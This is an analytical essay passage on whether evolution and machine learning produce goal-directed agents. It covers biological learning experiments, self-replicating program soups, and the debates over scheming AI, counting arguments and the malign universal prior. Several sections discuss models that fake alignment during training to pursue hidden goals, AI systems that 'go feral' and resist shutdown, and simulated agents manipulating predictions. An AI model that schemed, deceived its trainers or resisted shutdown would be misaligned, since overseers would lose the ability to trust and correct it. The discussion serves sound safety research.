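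Most life has evolved without neurons, including bacteria and plants, which make up most of the planet's living mass. Some microbes still behave a little like agents. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for longer when the concentration of a nutrient is rising, and turns in a random direction sooner when it is falling. This gets it to food from many starting points, but requires only a set of proteins that compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. The bacterium has no map of where the food is and does not compare plans.

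Nervous systems can also shrink. A sea squirt begins life as a tadpole-like larva that swims until it finds a place to settle. It then attaches itself, breaks down much of its larval nervous system and builds a simpler one, which is enough for an adult that filters food from seawater. Clams and mussels have lost the heads their ancestors had, although scallops, which can swim away from danger, have dozens of eyes. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, so an animal that sits still and filters water may well leave more offspring with less nervous tissue.

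### When learning beats a fixed response

Learning is only one ingredient of agency, but biologists can measure it. An animal that learns does some of its optimising within its own lifetime instead of relying entirely on fixed responses produced by past selection.

*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports a consensus that the predictability and timescale of environmental change are crucial to the evolution of learning, but adds that models define "change" differently. In a model from the early 1990s, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens separated two meanings. One is how well the best action in one generation predicts the best action in the next. The other is how well an individual's early experience predicts what will be best later in its life.

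A stripped-down version shows how they interact. An animal chooses between actions A and B, and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Let *q* be the share of generations in which A is right, *r* the probability that experience points to the right action, and *c* the cost of being able to learn. An animal born to choose A earns *q* on average and a learner earns *r* − *c*, so learning wins when

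*r* − *c* > *q*

If A is right in 95 per cent of generations and experience is 90 per cent reliable, the inborn preference does better even if learning carries no penalty. If A is right only half the time, a learner with the same experience and a penalty of 0.1 scores 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the inborn preference. But if experience is also right only half the time, the learner scores 0.4 and does worse than the inborn preference. Learning therefore does best when conditions differ between generations but stay stable within each one. The 2019 model of run-time search has no counterpart to *r*, since it assumes that each bit of search helps in the case at hand.

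Simple averages can also mislead when a whole generation faces the same conditions. Suppose the right choice leaves an average of two offspring and the wrong one 0.5, and choice A is right in 60 per cent of generations. A lineage that always chooses A grows in the long run by a factor of 2^0.6 × 0.5^0.4, or about 1.15 per generation, because a bad generation hits all its members at once. If its members instead learn from separate experiences that are 60 per cent reliable, 60 per cent of them choose correctly in each generation and the lineage grows by a factor of 1.4. A lineage whose members toss a coin grows by a factor of 1.25, which also beats always choosing A, so a changing environment can favour varied behaviour without favouring learning.

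How well learning works is also different from how valuable it is. Eliassen (2009) modelled foragers that learn when to leave a patch of food, and compared them with foragers that follow fixed, inherited rules and foragers given perfect information. Learning was most efficient when conditions varied little over time or between places, because estimates were then reliable, but it was most valuable when conditions did vary, because fixed rules then did badly.

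In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) tested the model on fruit flies over 30 generations. The flies chose between two media on which to lay their eggs, and bitter quinine acted as a warning about one of them. Because the experimenters decided which eggs would found the next generation, they could control both how often the same medium was the right choice and how reliably the warning predicted it. Some of these patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, as the model predicts. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) bred lines of flies prepared to learn from different kinds of experience. So selection for learning can produce a readiness to learn particular things rather than a general-purpose learner.

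### What learning costs

The cost *c* matters most when the two strategies are otherwise close, and its best-known measurements come from fruit flies. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept populations for 51 generations under conditions designed to favour learning. Flies encountered quinine in one egg-laying medium, and those that still avoided that medium hours later, when the quinine was gone, contributed more offspring. Within about 15 generations, the populations had become markedly better at learning which medium to avoid, and the improvement carried over to media they had never encountered.

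*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, a 2003 follow-up by the same two researchers, compared larvae from the selected populations with larvae from unselected control populations in competition for food. The larvae of the better learners consistently competed less well. Crossing populations within each group made no difference, which rules out inbreeding as the explanation. The larvae were at a disadvantage even though they weren't using the ability, since larvae don't choose where to lay eggs.

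Learning ability also trades off against lifespan. Burger, Kolß and colleagues found in *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) that flies selected for better learning had lifespans about 15 per cent shorter than controls. Flies selected for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that adapted to poor food over generations also became worse at learning.

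The drawbacks of learning vary between species, though. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps that researchers selected for fast learning. The selected wasps lived as long as the controls, and the researchers found no reduction in body fat, egg load or fecundity. The only sign of a drawback was that learning ability gradually fell back towards its original level once selection for it stopped. So the benefits of learning must outweigh its drawbacks, but those drawbacks can be small.

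### Advantages too small to count

A trait that has a net benefit may still fail to spread, because survival and reproduction depend partly on luck. The resulting random changes in how common a variant is are called genetic drift. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, the size of an idealised population in which variant frequencies would fluctuate as much as in the real one. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs any advantage smaller than about 1/Nₑ.

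In a species whose members carry two copies of each gene, a new mutation with no effect has roughly one chance in 2Nₑ of eventually spreading to the whole population. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how much an advantage *s* improves those odds. For small *s*, it multiplies them by about

4Nₑ*s* / (1 − e^(−4Nₑ*s*))

In a population with an Nₑ of 10,000, a mutation that slightly improves learning might raise the number of offspring by 0.1000 per cent, while the extra neurons it requires reduce that number by 0.0999 per cent. The net advantage is one in a million. According to the formula, this mutation is only 2 per cent more likely to spread than one with no effect. An equally small disadvantage would make it 2 per cent less likely to spread, so selection barely favours one over the other. With an advantage of 1/Nₑ, or one in 10,000, the mutation is about four times as likely to spread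 as one with no effect, and with an advantage of one in a thousand it is 40 times as likely. In a population with an Nₑ of 100 million, even the one-in-a-million advantage makes it 400 times as likely.

Population size affects what we can infer from living things. An animal may lack a useful cognitive ability because its population was too small for selection to favour the first steps towards it. A trait that is widespread in a small population may have spread by luck.

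### Coping with complexity and having goals

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave the best-known general account of the link between brains and environments in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). His environmental complexity thesis holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. This explains what cognition is for where it exists, which is a weaker claim than saying that complex environments will produce it. A clam, for example, faces many kinds of predator and responds to most of them by shutting its shell. Flexible behaviour is worth having only if different situations call for different responses and the animal can tell the situations apart, which is again Stephens's condition.

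Biologists often treat an evolved organism as an agent, describing it as though it were trying to maximise its reproductive success. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that this is legitimate only to the extent that the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. Some organisms lack full unity of purpose. For example, certain genes in male fruit flies disable the sperm that don't carry them, which helps the genes spread but makes the male less fertile. Okasha also argues that treating organisms as agents doesn't justify treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses between designs, or vice versa.

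*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, gives an example of how easily genes can be described as agents even when this adds nothing to the explanation. People like floppy ears and soft fur, so they breed the cocker spaniels that have them. One could also say that the dogs' genes cleverly manipulate the breeders by producing these traits, but the breeders' preferences and choices already explain the traits completely.

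### A function that needed stepping stones

Researchers can rerun evolution in software with one condition changed, which nobody can do with the history of life. In Avida, short computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space and processor time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues, reports an Avida experiment that distinguishes what a system can express from what selection can produce.

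Every population started from a hand-written program that could only copy itself. Programs earned extra processor time, and so copied themselves faster, if they computed certain logic functions on numbers they received. The hardest was EQU, which compares two binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NAND operations. The reward doubled with each additional NAND a function needed, from a factor of 2 for the simplest to 32 for EQU.

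When the researchers rewarded eight simpler functions as well as EQU, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded EQU alone, it evolved in none of 50. The instruction set was the same in both cases, so the same EQU programs were expressible. If the true success rate had been 46 per cent in the second case too, the chance of 50 failures in a row would have been about 4 in 100 trillion. (Fifty failures are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, so EQU may have been only very hard to reach.)

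The first programs to compute EQU differed from their parents by just one or two mutations, but they depended on many earlier mutations that had spread along with simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential. Some of the mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they first appeared, so selection got past at least a few steps that lowered fitness. The search mechanism in the noughts and crosses discussion brings no benefit until it is complete, so whether an optimiser reaches it can depend on whether the base objective happens to reward something useful along the way. In Avida, the researchers had set up those intermediate rewards themselves, and EQU is a logic function rather than an agent.

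### Replicators without a score

Avida's experimenters also supplied the first replicator. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one would arise without being supplied. Their main experiments used no fitness function. Each began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes in BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of those copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins the programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program that can overwrite itself, then splits the pair and returns both halves to the soup.

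Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a soup of programs that began as random strings. In 40 per cent of the runs, copies of a self-replicating program took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how far a compression program could shrink the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses well. The takeover rate stayed about the same when they switched off background mutation, and about half of the runs ended in a takeover when they also fixed the sequence of pairings. Only 3 in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs produced a takeover, compared with 22 per cent of equally short runs in which the researchers planted a working replicator at the start. They concluded that replicators mostly came from programs rewriting themselves and each other, and seldom from the random starting strings or mutation.

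A follow-up that shares two of the 2024 authors disputes part of this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises an individual replicator, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. The ordinary soup produced its first replicator after an average of 5 million programs. They then drew programs at random, with no interaction at all:

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
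|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, which makes exact copying much easier. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) cites a similar, older result, in which John Koza found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search.

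The comparison is less one-sided than the table suggests, because the fastest methods depend on byte frequencies that people chose with copying in mind. Drawing whole programs afresh also changes far more bytes than an interaction in the soup does, so Knierim and colleagues tried gradual mutation at rates close to the soup's own, changing between one byte in 200 and one in 50 at each step. With all byte values equally likely, this took between 200 million and 950 million programs, far more than the soup needed. With the best-tuned frequencies, it took between 520,000 and 1.9 million, fewer than the soup needed. Interaction between programs therefore does much better than untuned mutation, but it isn't a specially powerful way of searching.

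Replicators need interaction between programs to take over. Under mutation alone, each program changes independently, so a replicator has no way to spread. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that assembled code from too many layers of earlier copying. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under tight limits, but they no longer took over. Reaching a replicator and selecting for it are therefore separate events even in this small system, and we can't determine which one failed by measuring takeovers alone.

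In some programming languages, replicators can be written and selection favours them, yet none appear. SUBLEQ has a single instruction but can compute anything a computer can. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write in it is 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version. Planted replicators often took over in both versions, but none arose from a random start, even after billions of executions. Any one string of 25 bytes is about as unlikely to turn up at a given place as a particular 14-by-14 pattern in the Game of Life, and any variants that would also work evidently don't improve the odds enough. By contrast, a version of the language Forth has a one-byte replicator, and replicators took over almost all its soups within 1,000 epochs.

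That one-byte program, a single instruction that copies itself into the neighbouring program, also shows why a replicator is not yet an agent. The replicators in BFF are longer, but the example that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dissect is only a loop that copies one byte at a time and ignores whatever its neighbour contains. It produces copies next to almost any neighbour, which is weakly agent-like, but it represents no goal and doesn't choose between actions. Natural selection can act on replicators, and more complicated ones can follow. In soups that ran the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, several generations of replicators displaced one another as better methods of copying appeared. None of this amounts to a model of the world. Life on Earth consisted of replicators without nervous systems for roughly three billion years.

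### Does training reward survival?

If biological agents acquired their drives because of what evolution rewards, whether AI systems develop similar drives depends largely on whether machine learning rewards the same things. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025) argues that it doesn't, because the two processes select different things. Evolution acts on whole organisms, and an organism that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures by how well they perform tasks, and an individual system's persistence is not part of the objective. Drexler adds that many AI products combine several models that start up for one task and then stop, so it is often unclear what would be preserving itself.

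He expects the default result to be "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares AI development with breeding domestic animals, which humans select for usefulness. His main worry about such systems is that selection for pleasing people will produce ones that give people what they appear to want while undermining their judgement and abilities, much as social media algorithms do.

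The contrast with evolution is less sharp than Drexler makes it, because evolution doesn't select for survival as such either. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, and a honeybee dies when it stings a mammal to defend the hive. Animals mostly try to stay alive because that has usually helped them to reproduce. Leaving persistence out of the training objective therefore doesn't rule it out as a learned aim. Training could still produce that aim if persisting improves the score, as it could on a long task that a shutdown would interrupt.

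Drexler replies that arguments of this kind apply only to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that can reason about goals when asked. He accepts that such goals can arise from reinforcement learning, commercial pressure or training on text in which people pursue power and want to survive. He calls the result "contingent" agency and thinks developers can prevent or correct it more easily than a drive that organises the whole system. He may be right, but this makes his claim much narrower than his title, because it concerns what appears by default, which depends on the training.

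An earlier post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues against the distinction between reasoning about goals and having them. It uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to mean only that a system keeps steering towards an outcome, and argues that a system must do this to bring about a distant outcome despite unforeseen obstacles. One objection is that a person can plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. The post replies that this shows only that one can plan for X without wanting X, not that anything can do such planning without wanting anything at all. It accepts that language models seemed to have no preferences that stayed coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding software gave them some. Drexler could accept most of this too, since a system that pursues an assigned goal until the task ends still shows responsive agency.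 The remaining disagreement is over whether goals stay confined to the task when the task is long.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry sides with Drexler and contrasts the fixed drives of evolved creatures with the narrow, "programmed" goals of digital systems. "Programmed" is a poor description of a trained network, because a learned optimiser's objective may differ from the one its developers wrote.

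Boudry and Friederich develop the comparison with breeding in response to a 2023 argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet all three, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many docile and obedient dogs. They argue that natural selection favours selfishness because it is blind, meaning that no one with foresight decides which variants reproduce.

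They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development scores low on some of them. Engineers make large, deliberate changes rather than relying on small accidental ones, and companies copy ideas from each other, so lines of descent mix. Above all, people decide which systems to build, keep and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce its successor by making slightly varied copies of itself in competition with other models.

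According to Boudry and Friederich, AI development would become Darwinian if systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, varying, and competing for resources such as computing time and money. They think this would be very dangerous and that the survivors would probably resist being switched off. They class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because the copies don't vary. They also doubt that an intelligent system would leave its own development to blind selection when it could plan its successors.

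A critic can reply that competition between companies means no single developer controls the decision. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial rivalry because customers and regulators demanded it. Those are fair examples, but people can select only for or against what they notice, and a plane crash is hard to miss, while a harmful disposition in an AI system may never show up in tests. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is unusually opaque and answer that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, though they also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

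Deception is a harder case for Boudry and Friederich. A system that understood how its developers select could hide the traits they want to remove. They reply that this presupposes a selfish system, so it can't explain where selfishness comes from. They add that in a Darwinian version, the trait would have to build up over many generations of systems without developers reacting. But deception doesn't require selfishness. When the robot went to corner A during training, its only goal was to reach corner B later, and it had no interest in its own survival. Deception also doesn't require generations of released systems, because a single training run already includes a very large number of small selective steps. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave open the possibility of catastrophes without natural selection, so these objections limit the scope of their argument but don't refute it.

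Both essays are mainly about drives for survival and dominance, which breeding can change while leaving agency intact. A sheepdog pursues a goal across varied ground and adjusts to what the sheep do. Its breeders redirected a wolf's goals but kept its ability to pursue them. A neural network has no ancestor that was already an agent, although Drexler's point about human text suggests a partial substitute. Boudry and Friederich say of fighting dogs that everything in breeding depends on what the breeders want, and a growing number of AI developers want an agent they can sell.

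## Are most programs that fit the data agents?

Many systems could pass the same training, and the optimiser's inductive bias determines which one it produces. A counting argument tries to predict the result without studying that bias. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw will probably be an X. This works for lotteries because every ticket has the same chance of winning. Training may favour some systems over others, so the answer depends on what we count and how much weight we give each item.

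### Counting possible goals

The best-known version, in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), counts the goals a model could have. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A model that performs well because it aims at what training rewards needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current episode (the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to plan), because almost any such goal gives it a reason to perform well now and act later. If 1,000 possible goals lead to scheming and ten lead to honest good performance, and training is equally likely to produce each of them, it will produce a schemer 99 per cent of the time.

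Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and puts more trust in a "hazy" version. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The hazy argument doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely, but it doesn't yield a numerical probability, and Carlsmith admits that it is "not especially principled".

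Both versions start from models that already have goals. Carlsmith assumes that the AIs he discusses make and carry out plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives, which is nearly the definition of agent structure. He says the assumption isn't innocuous, and makes it to separate whether to expect goal-directed models from whether such models would scheme. His reasons for expecting goal-directedness don't involve counting: it should help with complex tasks, current techniques may push towards it, and it may be a by-product of other kinds of sophistication.

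The count therefore concerns only the share of schemers among agents, and doesn't show how many of the systems that pass training are agents. If 99 per cent of the agents were schemers but only one passing system in a hundred was an agent, fewer than 1 per cent of passing systems would be schemers.

Even if a model is an agent, any long-range goal it has must survive training. The model can protect the goal by faking good behaviour, as the robot on the grid did, but Carlsmith notes that training keeps adjusting the model's parameters. If the model's goals are a tangle of habits and rules of thumb, those adjustments may change the goals.

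### The same count applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits, matching its training examples without learning the pattern behind them, can do almost anything on other inputs. There are "more" overfitting networks, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one. But trained networks usually generalise, so something is wrong with the reasoning.

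Functions of seven bits are small enough to check this. Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If a network learns the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, about 18 quintillion. For any unseen input, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1, so if training picked one of them at random, we'd expect it to get 32 of the 64 unseen inputs right. Only about one in 220 billion of them gets 58 or more right. More data wouldn't help, because even after 127 inputs two functions remain, and they give different outputs for the last one.

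Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The networks predicted the unseen outputs far better than chance when the target function was simple, but did poorly when it was very complex.

Belrose and Pope use a larger example, the addition of four-digit numbers. A network can learn it from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, although an enormous number of functions fit those 992 pairs and fail on the rest. Networks can express such functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. These networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test set. Their parameters were usually close to those of networks that generalised, yet ordinary training does not produce such networks.

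Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For a die, we could count the six faces or the continuous range of orientations it can have in the air. Treating all those orientations as equally likely final positions would be wrong, because a die almost never comes to rest on a corner. Similarly, nothing about gradient descent makes all functions, or all goals, equally likely.

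They also doubt that we can infer much about a system's behaviour from its internal objective. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate operation plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If it compares enough plans, it will find ones that exploit errors in the estimate, such as having the staff constantly clean the operating theatre and never operate. It won't blackmail the hospital's managers, even though it searches hard for plans that minimise an explicit score. This is a good example of a learned optimiser that makes a poor agent. The example is less informative about systems that predict the consequences of their plans, since the hospital's system only compares new plans with old ones.

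The parody refutes a uniform count over functions, but overfitting is easier to detect than scheming. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a network on examples it hasn't seen. A schemer would pass those tests, because it performs well whenever it might be in training. So trained networks' good results on test data are strong evidence against overfitting but weak evidence about scheming.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming justifies so low a figure only if scheming was improbable to begin with. They also briefly give some reasons to expect training to avoid scheming. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. That would make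 scheming harder to learn, but they don't estimate by how much.

A uniform count over functions would predict very few agents of any kind, because most functions that fit the training data behave like noise on other inputs and so don't carry out plans. A commenter who defends counting arguments accepts that, other things being equal, they are evidence against a network being able to deceive effectively or plan far ahead. But the commenter adds that anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed these abilities. Carlsmith makes the same assumption, which can't be used to show that training produces agents.

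### How strongly networks prefer simple functions

To predict better, we need a measure of which functions training favours. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the map from each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function. If we choose the parameters at random, a function's probability, *P*(*f*), is the share of settings that produce it.

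They argued that this probability should fall exponentially as functions become more complex. The ideal measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs, but no procedure can compute it in general. They instead measured how well the list of outputs compresses, using a method related to the one used in zip files. A list of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a typical list of 128 coin tosses hardly compresses at all. Their theoretical argument predicts what a network's bias towards simple functions will look like if it has one, but doesn't prove that it does. Their experiments then found the predicted bias.

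Mingard and colleagues describe the bias as roughly

*P*(*f*) ∝ 2^(−*K*)

where *K* is the function's complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves a function's probability. But the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as about 2^*K*, so each extra bit also doubles the number of functions. The two effects cancel, and a randomly set network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. Training data can then decide between them.

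A slightly weaker bias would upset this balance. If *P*(*f*) fell as 2^(−0.9*K*), the total probability of all functions of complexity *K* would be proportional to 2^(0.1*K*). Functions with a complexity of 110 bits would then be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely in total as functions with a complexity of 10 bits, and a learner would mostly find complicated functions that happened to fit the data.

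Earlier work couldn't rule out that some other property of networks made them generalise, because nobody could vary the simplicity bias much. Mingard and colleagues varied it using networks whose neurons use the tanh response curve, in which the bias weakens when the random starting parameters are more spread out. They compared a narrow spread with one eight times as wide, in networks of ten layers with 40 neurons each, which can express all 2¹²⁸ functions. For each target function, they trained 1,000 networks from different random starts until each fitted 64 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64.

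On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while those with the stronger bias usually learned simpler ones. Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions grew with complexity faster than this bias reduced the probability of each one, and gradient descent couldn't compensate.

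Mingard and colleagues also tested whether random parameters predict the outcome of training. They sampled 100 million parameter settings to estimate how often networks produce functions of each complexity, and multiplied this by the probability that functions of that complexity would fit the training data. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, for example, has about a 0.12 per cent chance (0.9⁶⁴) of getting 64 random examples right. These products closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks found. So for this problem, gradient descent behaves roughly like a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data.

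Networks with a weaker simplicity bias also made more errors when trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or on 5,000 small photographs. The advantage of the stronger bias shrank when the researchers replaced a quarter or a half of the digit labels with wrong ones. These problems are too large for the full calculation, so this evidence is only qualitative.

A bias towards simplicity helps only because the problems people care about tend to have simple structure. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner does equally badly. The research also deals with classification, mostly in small, basic networks. It explains why networks generalise at all, but not why one design does better than another. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias.

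*K* describes only a network's outputs, which is the main limitation for the question of agents. A search procedure and a lookup table that give the same 128 outputs have the same *K*, so even a perfect measurement of *P*(*f*) would not show whether a network has agent structure.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger and others replied to Belrose and Pope that a counting argument should count parameter settings or programs, because training searches over those. A simple function then counts many times, because describing it takes up only a small part of the program and the rest can be anything.

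Suppose that a string of 200 random bits specifies a system. A system that applies the correct rule uses 30 of these bits and ignores the other 170, so 2¹⁷⁰ strings produce it. A look-up table for the seven-bit problem uses 10 bits to set up the look-up and 128 bits for its entries, and ignores the other 62. The 64 training examples fix 64 of the entries. The other 64 entries and the 62 ignored bits can take any values, so 2¹²⁶ strings produce a table that fits the data. There are 2⁶⁴ such tables and only one rule, but the rule has about 18 trillion (2⁴⁴) times as many strings as all the tables combined.

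Each training example adds one bit to what a table must fix and nothing to what a rule must fix. With 20 examples, tables and rules both need 30 fixed bits, so they are equally common. With fewer examples, most strings that fit the data are tables. Each additional example doubles the ratio of rules to tables. A weighted count therefore predicts that networks will generalise once they have enough data, so the parody is no longer an objection to it.

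This justifies counting, but not Carlsmith's conclusion, which depends on how many bits each type of model needs. Suppose an aligned model and a schemer share the same planning machinery. The aligned model needs *g* more bits to specify the right goal. The schemer can have whatever goal the random bits describe, but it needs *s* bits to work out that it is in training and should pretend to be aligned. The ratio of schemers to aligned models is then 2^(*g* − *s*). If *g* is 50, schemers outnumber aligned models by about a million to one when *s* is 30, but aligned models outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one when *s* is 60. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real network.

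The dispute under the essay is mostly about these two numbers. A supporter of the weighted count argued that leaving the goal open is simpler than specifying it, because "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". The supporter also thought *s* was close to zero for any very capable system, because such a system can already plan and reason about its situation. A sceptic replied that honest behaviour takes less computation than deception, and asked what counting adds once everything depends on the weights.

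The sceptic also cited a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that a system they had trained to collect the coin learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger goals would still have fitted the training data. The supporter answered that such game-playing systems can't scheme. Different goals make them behave differently, so training can distinguish between the goals, whereas all schemers would behave alike until they had an opportunity to pursue their goals.

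The calculation also assumes that a model stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope argue that this design is inefficient because it has to keep information that would be useful only for other goals. Carlsmith also thinks real models will quite likely be "messier". If a model's goals and abilities are intertwined, changing the goal means changing much of the model, and *g* and *s* are no longer separate quantities.

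The same calculation applies to agents in general, except that the bits for the planning machinery now matter. They cancelled out above because both models had that machinery, but a bundle of heuristics doesn't need it. Whether most strings that pass training are agents therefore depends on whether an agent or a bundle of heuristics is more compact. As with the mazes, that depends on how varied the task is.

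### Every program at once

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is the extreme case of a weighted count. It includes every computable predictor and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Programs that get the data wrong drop out, and the rest contribute to the next prediction in proportion to their weights. Suppose only two remain, a 10-bit program that predicts a 1 and a 12-bit program that predicts a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the prior gives the 1 a probability of 80 per cent.

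No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but theorists treat it as an ideal of learning from data. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that even this ideal might be dangerous, because agents could take control of its predictions. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument more fully. It goes roughly like this:

1. The prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so a short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can have a large weight.
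2. Some universes with simple laws would contain agents. Life, whose rules fit into a few lines, might be one.
3. Agents in such a universe could work out that its laws are simple. They could then infer that programs which simulate it, and read off a simple part of it as output, have weight in the universal prior.
4. If people elsewhere use that prior to make important decisions, the agents have a reason to influence it. They take control of the part of their universe that serves as output.
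5. They simulate other universes, find one where someone is using the prior, and output accurate predictions of that person's data. Inaccurate predictions would eliminate the program.
6. When an important decision comes up, they output whatever prediction will lead to the result they want.

The shortest way to predict something could be to simulate another universe. Xu compares this with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which every letter of a command has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write a long program in this language is to write it in ordinary Python, as a piece of text, and call the command that runs that text. The program then loses any safety features of the new language, because it runs as ordinary Python.

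Xu estimates how much information it takes to specify a universe with agents. In a convenient programming language, the rules of the Game of Life take about 6 bytes. A starting pattern on an 8-by-8 square takes another 8, and a rule for reading the output takes 2, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has shown that any 8-by-8 pattern leads to intelligent life.

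Even if the agents' universe is small, their program also has to compete with programs that predict the data directly. Suppose the best direct program describes our physics in 300 bits and uses another 200 to locate the data, such as the feed from a certain camera on Earth. The agents don't know which universe or camera matters, so they have to divide their output among many candidates, and each halving of our share adds one bit to their program's effective length. Their advantage is that they can ignore every candidate where nobody is using the prior for an important decision. Suppose this saves them *b* bits.

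| | Direct program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' universe and its output | 0 | 128 |
| Our physics | 300 | 300 |
| The location of the data | 200 | 200 − *b* |
| Total | 500 | 628 − *b* |

The agents' program outweighs the direct one if *b* is more than 128. If *b* is 150, the agents' program has 478 bits and about four million times the weight of the direct one. If *b* is 40, it has 588 bits and negligible weight. Xu guesses that the agents would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand within those universes. Those guesses amount to a saving of only 30 to 40 bits, well below the 128 needed here.

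Xu also argues that the data behind any important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so 1,000 bytes for a universe is very little by comparison. But the direct program has to account for the same megabyte, so only the difference in length between the two programs matters. Xu himself says that the agents' universe only has to be simple relative to equally accurate rivals. It is unknown whether any universe of agents meets this condition.

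### Objections to the universal prior argument

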